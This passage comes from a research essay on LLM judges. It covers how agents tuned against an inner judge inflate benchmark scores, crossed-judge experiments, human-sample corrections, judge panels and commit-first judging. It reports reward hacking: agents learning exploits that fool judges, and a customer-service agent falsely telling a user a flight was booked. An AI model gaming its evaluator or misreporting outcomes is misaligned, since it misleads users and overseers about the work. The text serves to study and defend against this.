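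Harfi and colleagues treat the smaller leads as the more cautious estimates, but they may not be closer to the truth. In a separate check, people marked 60 replies from all categories using the same criteria. Their marks agreed most closely with GPT-5.4's in the category where GPT-5.5's lead was so large, at 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The check included only 20 replies from that category, but it is still a reason not to assume that an outside judge is right whenever it disagrees with a judge from the leading model's family.

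All three judges also used the criteria GPT-5.4 had written. If those criteria happen to describe the kind of help GPT models offer, changing the judge would leave that advantage in place. Some evidence suggests that the criteria reflect what people want. When the researchers showed them to Gemini 2.5 Pro before it replied, people preferred the new replies to those it wrote without the criteria in 80% of 144 comparisons, leaving out ties. This is a rare case in which people confirmed that aiming at a model's marking criteria improved the work.

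### How a gain can survive and still be inflated

The table brings these results together. "Outside check" means evidence about quality that didn't come from an LLM judge.

| Study | What the developers tuned | Inner judge | Evaluator | Result of the change | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and Velásquez | Prompt for ethical advice | Claude Haiku, then Grok | Claude Haiku and Grok | Grok-tuned prompt scored higher with both evaluators | None |
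| Elganayni and colleagues | Prompts for law exams | Qwen3 32B or DeepSeek-V3 | Both | Qwen-tuned prompts scored higher on average with both | Researchers read ten answers |
| Wu and colleagues, reasoning problems | Prompts | Llama 3.3, then Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Known answers | Accuracy rose on geometric shapes | Known answers |
| Wu and colleagues, open questions | Prompts | Llama 3.3 | Llama 3.3, then four others | Lead of 0.18 became 0.09 to 0.20 | People compared 20 pairs of answers |
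| Li | Memory system, not tuned by a judge | None | Gemini 3 Flash, then Claude Opus 4.7 | Lead of 6.1 points became 7.5 | Exact answers on a separate test |
| Harfi and colleagues | Nothing | None | GPT-5.4, then Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 | Lead of 25.5 points became 8.2 and 5.0 | People marked 60 replies |

Only the first four rows involve an inner judge, and all four concern the wording of a prompt. None of these studies changed the judge inside an agent that searches for information or revises its work over many steps. In the last two rows, changing the evaluator tests for family preference and differences in strictness. A stable result there can't show that an agent with an inner judge is free of coupling.

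A gain can persist through several changes of evaluator without being real. In Zhou's mathematics experiment, training on a Qwen judge's verdicts raised the scores given by Gemma and Llama evaluators but didn't improve accuracy. A developer without the answer key would have seen the gain apparently confirmed. The gap between the evaluators' scores would also have understated the inflation.

Adding an evaluator helps less than adding an independent test would. Wu and colleagues' four outside judges all scored the same answers against the same references, so their scores were far from independent.

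Changing the evaluator's model also usually leaves its instructions unchanged. If a rubric omits accuracy, any judge that follows it will reward a fluent but wrong answer. Changing only the evaluator's model would therefore not have revealed the disagreement that Mahmoud and colleagues found between judges with and without the rubric.

A gain that shrinks under a new evaluator is ambiguous too, because judges differ in how widely they spread their scores. Developers can partly correct for this by also re-scoring outputs from before the tuning and dividing each evaluator's gain by the spread of its scores on those outputs. If the gain still shrinks by much more than chance would explain, coupling becomes a more likely cause.

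## Experiments that separate the judge from the evaluator

Re-scoring changes only the evaluator, and re-optimising changes only the inner judge. An experiment that tests every combination of inner judge and evaluator can separate the effect of coupling from the effects of a good inner judge or an evaluator that tends to give high scores.

### Crossing two inner judges with two evaluators

This experiment uses two judges, A and B, from different model families. The developer runs the agent once with A as its inner judge and once with B, and keeps everything else the same: the model that writes the outputs, the tasks, the judges' instructions, and the number of candidates or training steps. A and B then each score both sets of finished outputs. These should be new scores, because the scores used to select a draft are partly luck. If the inner judge's scores were used to tune a prompt or a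 model, the outputs should come from new tasks.

$Y(A,B)$ is the average score that evaluator B gives to outputs tuned with inner judge A. Here are some invented results on a 100-point scale.

| | Scored by A | Scored by B |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned with inner judge A | 78 | 70 |
| Tuned with inner judge B | 72 | 75 |

Evaluator A puts the A-tuned outputs 6 points ahead, and evaluator B puts them 5 points behind. The coupling is the difference between those two margins:

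$$[Y(A,A)-Y(B,A)]-[Y(A,B)-Y(B,B)] = 6-(-5) = 11,$$

or 5.5 points per judge.

An evaluator's overall leniency doesn't affect this number. If B gave everything 10 points more, its scores would be 80 and 85, and its margin would still be −5. The overall quality of an inner judge also cancels. If A were better at picking drafts and added 4 points to both scores in the top row, the margins would be 10 and −1, still 11 apart. Errors that A and B share cancel too. If the agent learned a trick from tuning with either judge that earned 20 undeserved points from both evaluators, all four scores would rise by 20 and the result would still be 11. The formula therefore measures only the extra coupling from matching the inner judge to the evaluator.

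The 5.5 is an average, and the four scores aren't enough to tell whether A contributed all 11 points and B none. A third evaluator, unrelated to either, can split the total. If it gave both sets of outputs 74, A's share would be 6 points and B's would be 5. *CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI companions, uses a neutral group in a similar way to measure family preference. For each conversation, it calculates how far a judge's score exceeds the other judges' average. It then compares that excess for models from the judge's own developer with the excess for models unrelated to any judge. Excluding its scores for itself, GPT-5.1 gave other models from its developer an extra 0.17 points in English and 0.26 in Chinese.

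In *Preference Leakage*, Li and colleagues used a crossed design, pairing each of two sources of training data with each of two judges. If a student model wins a share $a$ of comparisons under the judge that supplied its training data and $b$ under the other judge, their formula reduces to $(a-b)/(a+b)$, averaged over the two students. A score of 23.6% therefore corresponds to the related judge awarding about 1.6 times as many wins as the unrelated one, not to a gap of 23.6 percentage points. Replacing the training data with an inner judge would make their experiment a test of metric coupling. The re-scoring check by Wu and colleagues fills in only one row of such a crossed table.

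In a test for a family effect, the matching judge and evaluator should be different models from the same family. For example, one pair could use a small Gemini model as the agent's judge and a larger one as the evaluator, and the other could use two GPT models. Using one model in both roles measures the most extreme overlap and provides little evidence about different models from the same family.

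### When leniency does not cancel

Leniency cancels only if it adds the same amount to every score. Suppose the A-tuned outputs really are better, and evaluator A's scores are spread twice as widely as B's. The margin might be 8 points under A and 4 under B, and the 4-point difference would look like coupling when there was none.

*CoMPASS* (2026) shows that changing the judge can change a benchmark's results. It measures whether chatbots encourage one-sided emotional attachment by subtracting each model's score in control conversations from its score in test conversations. One judge gave the controls an average score of 0.29, while a second rarely gave a zero and averaged 1.21. The two judges ranked the chatbots almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. But under the second judge, the effects shrank or changed sign for the models with the lowest control scores, and both Claude models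 had negative effects on all three dimensions.

As with re-scoring, one remedy is to divide each evaluator's margin by the spread of its scores on untuned outputs. Another is to drop scores and have each evaluator choose between the A-tuned and B-tuned outputs for the same task. Coupling is then the A-tuned outputs' win rate under evaluator A minus their win rate under evaluator B. Ansari and colleagues based their main analysis of self-preference on ranks for this reason.

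With more than two judges, a regression can estimate each evaluator's severity, the quality of each inner judge's selections, and the extra score when the two match. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) fits such a model to selections that language models made and ten judges scored. It found no significant self-preference on average once it let the effect differ between judges, but the effect varied a lot between them. Particular judges can therefore show strong coupling even when the average is near zero, so a developer needs the estimate for the judge in use.

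### Adding a baseline and an anchor

An unoptimised baseline and a human anchor can reveal the errors that both families share. In the example, the developer could also score untuned outputs and have people rate all three sets on the same scale, without knowing which outputs are which.

| Outputs | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 65 | 64 | 62 |
| Tuned with inner judge A | 78 | 70 | 64 |
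| Tuned with inner judge B | 72 | 75 | 65 |

Tuning with A raised the score by 13 points under A, 6 under B and 2 under the human raters. Subtracting the human raters' 2-point gain leaves inflation of 11 points under A and 4 under B. Tuning with B inflated the score by 4 points under A and 8 under B. Inflation therefore averages 9.5 points when the judge and evaluator match and 4 when they don't, the same 5.5-point difference as before. Changing to an evaluator from the other family would remove those 5.5 points and leave the other 4.

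The baseline should use as much computation as the tuned version. For best-of-N selection, it can be a random pick from the same N candidates, and for a revision loop, it can be the same number of redrafts without the judge's scores or critiques. Otherwise the judge gets credit for improvements that come from extra drafting. Sampling the baseline more than once also helps, because an unusually bad baseline output makes every tuned version look good on that task. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), the scores of different versions on the same prompt correlated at 0.49 when they shared a single baseline sample, and at 0.12 when they shared the average of two.

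The anchor has to stay hidden from the developers as well as the agent. If developers try ten configurations and publish the one with the best human ratings, they have used the anchor to select it, and its score will be too high. Leaks can also be indirect. Dietz and colleagues note in *Insider Knowledge* that lists of expected facts, which many evaluators use, are now part of the systems under evaluation. For tasks that a judge can solve, Zhou's check is a cheap supplement to an anchor. The judge works out its own answer without seeing the candidate's, so the check still relies on a model.

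### Increasing the optimisation pressure

A single tuned version shows how much inflation there is at one level of pressure. A series shows where the judge's score and true quality part. For training, the developer can save the model at regular intervals and have both evaluators and the anchor score each saved version. For best-of-N selection, one large batch of candidates covers every smaller $N$. If the inner judge ranks $M$ candidates without ties, the one in position $i$ from the bottom is the winner of a random subset of size $N$ with probability

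$$\binom{i-1}{N-1}\bigg/\binom{M}{N}.$$

Weighting the candidates' evaluator scores and human ratings by these probabilities gives the expected result of best-of-N selection. With 64 candidates and $N=16$, the top candidate has a weight of 25%, and the top eight together have 91%, so human raters can concentrate on those eight. The series should extend to the number of candidates the agent will use in practice. In *Time to REFLECT*, judges lost less accuracy with larger sets when they assessed final reports than when they assessed the steps that led to them.

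The table shows how to read the changes as pressure increases, assuming that the scores are on comparable scales.

| Evaluator that matches the inner judge | Evaluator from another family | Anchor | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises as much | Rises as much | The work improved |
| Rises | Rises much less | Flat | Errors specific to one family inflated the score |
| Rises | Rises as much | Flat or falling | Both families share the errors, so changing the evaluator's family won't help |
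| Flat, though the inner judge's score rises | Flat | Flat | The exploit depends on the inner judge's own prompt or conversation |
| Flat | Rises | Rises | The matching evaluator underrates a real improvement, perhaps because its scores are near their maximum |

Real results will often be a mixture. The second and third patterns can occur together, as in the worked example.

A gap between a judge and the anchor can also mean that they measure different things. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, compared two customer-service agents on retail tasks, with a reward based on whether the customer database ended up in the right state. By that reward, an agent built on GPT-4o scored 9 points lower than one built on Claude, but GPT-6 Sol, as the judge, put the GPT-4o agent 17.8 points ahead. The retailer's written policy prohibited calling a tool and messaging the customer in the same turn.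 The Claude agent broke this rule in every conversation. When GPT-6 Sol rejected one of that agent's conversations that was successful by the reward, it cited the rule nearly a third of the time. The reward didn't depend on the rule, but the judge was prompted to check whether the agent had followed the policy. It's debatable which was right. A developer has to decide what counts as quality before collecting the anchor, or a difference in standards will look like inflation.

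### Tasks, runs and chance

Every evaluator should score the outputs for the same tasks, so that the developer can calculate the coupling for each task and average the results. This largely cancels out differences in difficulty between tasks.

More tasks don't make up for having too few optimisation runs. Two runs with the same inner judge can end with quite different prompts or models, and everything that a run produces shares its accidents. The unit of replication is therefore a pair of runs, one with each inner judge. Suppose that the true coupling varies between pairs of runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, and that the measured coupling varies between tasks within a pair with a standard deviation of 20. With $R$ pairs of runs and $T$ fresh tasks for each, the standard error is

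$$\sqrt{\frac{4^2}{R}+\frac{20^2}{RT}}.$$

An estimate from one pair scored on 200 tasks has a standard error of 4.2 points. Increasing the number of tasks to 2,000 reduces it only to 4.0, while running five pairs on 200 tasks each reduces it to 1.9. With five pairs, an estimate of 11 points would have a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 16. With three pairs, the lower end of the interval would be close to zero. Elganayni and colleagues had only one pair for each model in their law-exam study, so they could not estimate the variation between runs.

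*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how the choice of unit of analysis can change a conclusion. It trained models on judges' scores and measured how far they absorbed the judges' traits. Models absorbed more when the judge was the same model as the one being trained than when it came from another family. An analysis that gave more weight to more precise comparisons put the difference at 0.0100, with an interval of 0.0062 to 0.0138. Another analysis resampled whole experimental conditions and pairs of training runs, with equal weight. Its estimate was slightly larger, at 0.0114, but its interval of −0.0004 to 0.0233 included zero.

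### Correcting judge scores with a human sample

People can rarely rate every output, but they can rate a random sample and measure the judge's average error on it. *Prediction-powered inference* subtracts that error from the judge's overall average. In the version given by *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the corrected score is

$$\hat\theta = \hat p-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j-Y_j),$$

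where $\hat p$ is the judge's pass rate on the main set of outputs, $m$ is the number of outputs that people also marked, and $\hat Y_j$ and $Y_j$ are the judge's verdict and the human verdict on output $j$, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

Suppose the judge passes 80% of 1,000 reports. On a separate random sample of 100, it passes 82 and human graders pass 70. The judge's pass rate on the sample is 12 percentage points too high, so the corrected pass rate for the 1,000 reports is 80% − 12% = 68%. This estimate is right on average whatever causes the judge's errors, as long as the sample is random and comes from the same system.

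The estimate is less precise than the 1,000 judgments might suggest. If the judge and the people disagreed on 18 of the 100 reports, the 95% margin of error is about 8.4 points, compared with 9.0 for the 100 human verdicts alone. Averaging over many outputs reduces the effect of the judge's random variation, but only the human sample shows how biased the judge is.

With a poor judge, the correction can add more noise than it removes. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the data, so that a useless judge hardly affects the result. Small samples are still a problem because they make the weight uncertain. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a statistics package that doesn't report corrected results with fewer than 15 human-labelled items. Li suggests about 40 tasks as a rough minimum for comparing two agents.

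The purpose of the crossed experiment is to measure the size of the correction. Inflation is an evaluator's average error on the A-tuned outputs minus its average error on the untuned ones. Humans therefore have to rate a sample from all three sets of outputs, and the same ratings can be used for both evaluators. A developer who measured the error only on untuned outputs and subtracted it from every set's scores would be assuming that tuning caused no inflation.

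In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) use a small labelled sample from one system to fit a curve that converts judge scores into estimates of the reference scores. For each new system, they collect another 50 to 200 labels and test whether the estimates still match the actual reference scores on average. If they don't, the developer has to refit the curve or refrain from reporting an absolute score.

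Landesberg and Narayan tried this on nearly 5,000 prompts, with a curve fitted to answers from a Llama model. The curve stayed accurate for the same model with a different random seed, for a larger Llama model and for a changed system prompt. But it overestimated the quality of a version told to give unhelpful answers by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate coding experiment, GPT-4o-mini's converted scores for its own programs were 0.065 too high.

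In the main experiment, the reference scores came from GPT-5 and the judge was GPT-4.1-nano, also from OpenAI. The result shows that the test can catch a bad conversion, but the test would have missed any error that the two models share. It also checks only the average, so overrating some answers and underrating others can cancel out. Passing the test with few labels is weak evidence. For example, if the individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, 100 labels leave a margin of error of about 0.04 either way.

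### Why a correction fails on the next version

Another common correction uses a judge's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) develops confidence intervals for it and shows how to divide the human labels between types of response to make those intervals narrower. If the judge accepts a share $t$ of correct outputs and $f$ of wrong ones, and passes a share $p$ of all outputs, the corrected success rate is

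$$\frac{p-f}{t-f}.$$

This works for a new agent, even one that succeeds more often, if $t$ and $f$ stay the same. Li tested whether they do, using patches for 250 software issues from 35 public versions of one coding agent, each built on a different model or configuration. Running the projects' own tests showed which patches worked. Three judges (GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash) saw only the issue and the patch.

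GPT-6 Sol accepted from 2% to 69% of failed patches, depending on which version of the agent wrote them. On the same issues, all three judges accepted failed patches more often when more capable versions wrote them, with an average rank correlation of 0.82. The pattern held for eight versions of another coding agent.

A hypothetical example shows how this affects the correction. An old version solves 50% of issues, and a judge accepts 90% of its good patches and 50% of its bad ones, for a pass rate of 70%. A new version solves 54%, and the judge still accepts 90% of its good patches but now accepts 60% of its bad ones, so the pass rate rises to 76.2%. The uncorrected gain is 6.2 points, while the true gain is 4. Applying the old error rates to the new version gives a corrected success rate of $(76.2-50)/0.4$, or 65.5%, and a gain of 15.5 points. The judge's extra leniency added 4.6 points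 to the new version's pass rate, and dividing by 0.4 increased that error to 11.5 points.

In Li's data, correcting the new version with the old version's error rates increased the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The error increased in 59 of 60 combinations of a judge and a pair of versions. Part of the increase came from sampling noise, which the division in the correction also magnifies. For simulated judges with the same error rates for every version, the correction multiplied the error by about 1.7, compared with 5.2 for the real judges.

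The agents in this study differed from one another, but none was tuned to the judges. An agent that has learned to exploit a judge would probably change the error rates more. The reference tests also sometimes reject good patches. A GPT-5.5 reviewer disagreed with the tests on 23% of a sample of failed patches that most of the judges had accepted. Those disagreements weren't more common for the stronger agents, so they don't appear to explain the trend, but no human review has confirmed this.

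Many developers monitor a judge by having it re-score a fixed set of labelled outputs. This can show that the judge has changed, but it can't reveal errors that occur only on a new agent's outputs, because those outputs aren't in the set.

Li recommends labelling both versions' outputs on a random sample of current tasks and using PPI++ to estimate the difference. With 80 labelled tasks, the judge narrowed the confidence interval only slightly, from 14.9 points to 14.2, while the untuned correction widened it to 19.8. If two versions differ in outcome on a quarter of tasks and by 5 points in success rate, an 80% chance of detecting the difference across a pool of 300 tasks requires 217 labelled tasks without a judge and about 202 with a fairly good one. Generalising to future tasks requires 778 without a judge and 613 with the same judge. A few dozen human ratings are therefore enough to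 detect inflation of 20 points but not to confirm a 5-point gain.

### Safeguards, and why validation expires

In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz and colleagues pair each hazard of LLM judging with a way to measure it and a safeguard. They suggest reserving one model family for evaluation, excluding the votes of panel members related to the system under test, and hiding the evaluators and changing them regularly. They also recommend collecting fresh human labels and grading against information a model can't guess, such as facts selected by people.

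Reserving a model family for evaluation would remove the part of the inflation that the crossed experiment measures but leave the shared part. It also depends on every developer keeping that family out of their agents. Leaving out related judges requires knowing which ones are related, and companies often don't disclose that. Rotating evaluators makes it harder to tune an agent to any one of them, but each change alters the scoring scale. Organisers would need to have the old and new evaluators score some of the same outputs before comparing results across years.

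*LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, a 2026 workshop paper by Dietz, argues that even a validated judge won't remain valid. Researchers validate a judge by comparing its judgments with people's on the systems available at the time, few of which contain a judge. Developers then learn that the judge agrees with people and build it, or something like it, into their systems. Those systems often improve, but the judge now scores a kind of system on which nobody has validated it. The leaderboard increasingly measures access to the judge's preferences, so developers may adopt worse systems.

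Most of the safeguards have the same weakness, because developers can build them into their systems too. Zhou's policy learned to fool a whole panel, and the University of New Hampshire essay on the same argument adds that varying a prompt's wording doesn't change what the model recognises. The argument is weaker for an evaluator that stays secret and scores each system only once, because developers then have little to copy or train against. But a secret evaluator can still share errors with the public judges that developers use.

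Dietz proposes repeating the validation in every evaluation cycle, with new human judgments of the current systems. A validated judge's scores would then apply only to the datasets, human labels and kinds of system in that validation. *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) provides software and baseline judges for such comparisons. Dietz gives no data on how quickly a validation goes out of date, but Li's results suggest that a single upgrade can make it outdated, even if the new version contains no judge.

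### What a paper should disclose

Readers can't assess the risk of coupling unless they know exactly which judges the developers used and how. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, point out that replacing the evaluator can change a score even when the responses stay the same. The prompt matters as well. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), filling a judge's prompt mostly with examples of accepted answers raised the measured accuracy of unchanged answers by 26.8 points on one set of questions about videos. A paper that reports a gain from an agent with an inner judge should state:

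- the exact versions of the inner judge, the evaluator and the model that writes the outputs, with any known family or training relationship between them
- both judges' full prompts, including rubrics and examples
- the number of candidates, revision rounds or training steps, and how many configurations the developers tried before choosing one
- the scores of unoptimised outputs under every evaluator, and all four scores if the developers crossed two judges
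- the number of independent optimisation runs and how much their results varied
- what served as the anchor, how many outputs it covered, and whether the agent or its developers could see it
- when people last checked the evaluator, and on which systems' outputs

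## Evaluators built to be harder to exploit

Developers have proposed several evaluators that should give an agent less to exploit. To show that one works, a developer has to let an agent optimise against it and then check the outputs with an anchor, but few have done both.

### Making the judge solve the task first

Commit-first judging, which nearly eliminated false positives in Zhou's mathematics experiments, has the best record so far. Idil Gozel tested it on code in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (September 2026), using a search that could optimise against the judge for many rounds.

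Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to four small Python tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged them using G-Eval, a judging template from the open-source package DeepEval. In each of twelve rounds, Sonnet wrote eight candidates. Half of each candidate's score came from unit tests visible to the search and half from the judge. The best two candidates seeded the next round, so the loop combined best-of-N selection with revision. Gozel also ran all 96 candidates through tests hidden from the search and counted those that scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the hidden tests.

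| Task | Judging method | High-scoring failures out of 96, in two runs | Hidden checks passed in the final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | Standard G-Eval | 90 and 93 | 67% in both runs |
| Merging intervals | Commit-first | 0 and 0 | 100% in both runs |
| Parsing durations | Standard G-Eval | 37 and 41 | 100% in both runs |
| Parsing durations | Commit-first | 50 and 75 | 96% in one run, 67% in the other |

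The interval task required code that merges intervals that overlap or touch. The winning code also merged intervals one unit apart, so (1, 2) and (3, 4) became (1, 4). None of the visible tests covered that case. Opus correctly described what the faulty line did but gave it as a reason for a perfect score, because it took such intervals to be touching. The gap between score and correctness was there from the first round because Sonnet made a mistake that Opus shared, so the search didn't have to discover an exploit. Both are Claude models, but the experiment had no judge from another developer, so it can't show whether the family relationship mattered.

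For commit-first judging, Opus solved each task once before the search began, and the system compared every candidate with that solution. On the interval task, Opus's solution was correct and the failures disappeared. On the duration task, its solution accepted malformed text that it should have rejected, so candidates that correctly rejected it lost points. One run ended with candidates that passed 67% of the hidden checks, the same share as Opus's own solution, while the evaluator's score was 0.99. The standard judge had wrongly accepted more than a third of the candidates, but both of its runs recovered by the end, so commit-first judging left the search with worse code.

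Sonnet solved the other two tasks correctly from the first round, so neither method had anything to get wrong.

### Testing whether the judge can do the task

Gozel proposes a check to run before relying on commit-first judging, in which the judge attempts the tasks itself and its solutions are scored with the hidden tests. Three attempts at each of the four tasks cost about 15 pence for Opus and 3 pence for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus solved the interval task in one of its three attempts, and Haiku solved it in all three. Neither solved the duration task.

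Haiku also did better as an ordinary judge of the interval task. With the standard template, only 4 of 96 candidates scored well but failed the hidden tests, and the search ended with correct code. A developer who picked the judge by its general ability would have chosen Opus and ended up with incorrect code. The Haiku result comes from a single run, though.

Three attempts are also too few to predict much, since one success in three is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. If Opus solves the interval task a third of the time, it had only a one-in-nine chance of committing to a correct solution in both runs, so the two perfect results may be partly luck. Thirty attempts would have cost less than 40 pence per task and given a much better estimate.

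The check can be useful even though anyone with hidden tests could grade the agent's work directly. Running the tests only on the judge's solutions keeps them away from the agent, and the judge's results on a few tasks with tests can indicate how it will do on similar tasks that have none. The tasks would have to be very similar, because Opus's success varied even between small Python functions.

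The study is a small demonstration, with four tasks, at most two runs per setting and models from one family. Gozel's preset rule for admitting tasks excluded all four, one because Sonnet solved it too easily and three because their hidden tests were too coarse. Gozel calls the rule a design error and reports every task anyway. The coarseness matters because the interval task had only three hidden checks, so a score of 67% means failing one of them. Two of the thirteen hidden checks tested requirements that weren't in the instructions, but dropping them doesn't change any of the counts in the table. Gozel is founding a company that assesses evaluators. The experiment cost about £27, so other researchers could easily repeat it with more tasks and judges from several developers.

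Commit-first judging seems to be rare as a default. Gozel examined the judge templates in eight widely used evaluation frameworks, including LangChain and MLflow. None of the 24 templates for tasks with a definite answer made the judge commit to its own answer first. Thirteen gave the judge a reference answer, which should protect better than the judge's own answer if the reference is right, so the count of zero somewhat overstates the danger. Nine told the judge to work through the problem with the candidate already in view, an instruction that failed in Zhou's experiments. All nine contain the same typing error, which shows that they came from a single prompt. An agent's developer and a benchmark's developer who both start from these defaults may therefore unknowingly end up with nearly the same judging prompt.

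Commit-first judging in both roles would cap metric coupling, because a wrong answer could pass both judges only if both had independently committed to it. Suppose the inner judge is wrong on 10% of tasks, and the benchmark evaluator makes the identical mistake on half of those. Wrong answers could then pass both judges on at most 5% of tasks, however hard the agent optimises. A closely related evaluator would make the identical mistake more often, so model family would still matter, but within a much smaller range.

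### What a panel of judges averages out

A more common defence is to average the scores of several judges. If $k$ judges have errors of variance $e$ that correlate with one another at $r$, the error of their average has variance

$$e\cdot\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k},$$

which falls only as far as $re$, the part that all the judges share, however large the panel.

In the two-judge model, using a panel as the inner judge improves the agent's choices but doesn't reduce inflation's share of the benchmark gain. With 16 candidates, equal variance in quality and error, and $r=0.31$ between all the judges, replacing one inner judge with five raises the true gain from 1.25 to 1.47 and the inflation from 0.39 to 0.45, which is still 24% of the benchmark gain.

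A panel of benchmark evaluators only dilutes the inflation, because the panel's inflation is the average of its members' individual inflation. With a single inner judge, an evaluator from the same developer and architecture ($r=0.47$) would inflate the score by 0.59. Adding two unrelated evaluators ($r=0.31$) would lower this to 0.45, but using only the two unrelated evaluators would lower it to 0.39.

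The value of $r$ may be higher than 0.31 for the strongest models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. They were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Choosing judges from different companies did not visibly reduce the correlation, which across all the frontier models tested averaged 0.42 between models from different developers and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

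Errors in the answer key may account for a good part of this. When a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong on that pair. If 3% of the labels were wrong and each judge otherwise erred independently 5% of the time, the judges would appear to be 92% accurate, with errors correlated at 0.33. The pairs came from RewardBench 2, which *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* avoided because language models supplied the labels in several categories. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels, but on a panel of weaker judges, where a few wrong labels matter much less.

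The study's most useful finding for someone assembling a panel is that frontier models and small open models shared few errors, with an average correlation of 0.07. Adding five small models to six frontier ones doubled the panel's independent information, from the equivalent of 1.9 judges to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of the pairs, while GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%. Small models are also easier to exploit, and nobody in this study optimised against the panel.

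*Nine Judges* supports the same conclusion with older models. In each of its three most closely correlated pairs, the two judges came from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60, whereas the two OpenAI judges correlated at 0.44. All nine judges agreed on 319 items but were wrong on 9.1% of them. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or using a statistical model of their error rates, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

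When a panel supplies the training reward, the model learns the panel's shared errors, as happened with Zhou's panel. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), the judges' shared doubts led to refusals in the trained model, and using a jury did not remove them.

### Reward models with separate pretraining

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) built their own reward models at Google to control how much training their judges shared. They pretrained T5, a small language model, five times from scratch, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of text each version read. They then fine-tuned each version five times on the same data. The resulting 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary answers.

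The researchers used one reward model to pick the best of up to 64 candidates, then scored its picks with the others. Models that shared the picker's pretraining gave those picks clearly higher scores than separately pretrained models did. The models were otherwise the same, so this is unusually clean evidence that a shared origin makes one judge's errors carry over to another. The difference persisted in larger models, up to the 3 billion parameters tested.

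Averaging five separately pretrained reward models also worked better than averaging five that shared their pretraining. In a summarisation task, a larger T5 model trained on the same human preferences rated the selected summaries above the untuned model's 90% of the time with separate pretraining, 87.3% with shared pretraining and 85.3% with a single reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried Google's PaLM 2, which had not been trained on those preferences, as the evaluator. Its ratings of models trained by reinforcement learning fell more than the T5 model's as training moved them further from the original, so the T5 evaluator had missed part of the over-optimisation.

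Even when the panel's members were pretrained separately, they all rewarded the same five exploits. An assistant trained to be helpful began to format about half of its answers as lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for quality, and became short and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. The researchers suggest that the members' agreement is most misleading on outputs unlike any they were trained on, which optimisation leads the model to produce.

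These were small reward models from 2023, and no people rated the outputs. Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computing resources such panels need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions in which the members share one base model and differ only in their final scoring layers or in small added modules. Eisenstein and colleagues' results imply that sharing a base model removes some of the independence that makes a panel useful.

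### Judges fitted to real outcomes

Developers who know how some past runs turned out can use those runs to improve the judge. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RubricForge, which prompts a language model to rewrite the judge's rubric using the cases the judge got wrong and their true outcomes. One customer-service agent, for example, told a user that a flight was booked after the booking tool had returned an error. The judge passed this run with the original rubric but failed it with the new one.

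On 52 failed customer-service runs, the new rubric reduced false passes from 9 to 6. That is a third fewer, not roughly half as Quinn and colleagues describe it, and a difference of three cases could easily be chance. On a shopping benchmark, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47. The judge, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, passed just 2 of the 10 successful customer-service runs with either rubric. All the runs were finished before the judging began, so the study doesn't show whether the rubric would withstand an agent that optimises against it.

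Tuning a judge on a few examples can also give a false impression of progress. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes developers who tuned a judge on 15 code directories until it matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, it matched human labels 51.9% of the time. If the 15 were among the 54, the judge matched on only about 41% of the other 39.

In *JET*, Teng, Cai and An (2026) tested a fitted judge under optimisation. Their judge is a program that extracts facts from an agent's run, asks a language model for an assessment and adjusts the score. They had GPT-5.5 improve this program on 500 clothing purchases with known rewards, then froze it. The frozen judge guided 40 rounds of rewriting a shopping agent's code on 500 tasks involving other kinds of products. Neither the judge nor the search had access to the true rewards for those tasks. The table gives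 averages, on a scale from 0 to 1, over five searches that started from an untuned agent.

| What guided the search | Its own score for the final agent | True reward on the same tasks | True reward on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code-writing model's own scores | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| A judge with a fixed rubric | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The fitted judge | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

When the code-writing model scored its own work, it overestimated the final agent's performance by 0.17. The fitted judge slightly underestimated its agent's performance, even after 40 rounds of selection, and led to the best results on new tasks. This is the best evidence here that a judge can be both more useful and harder to exploit.

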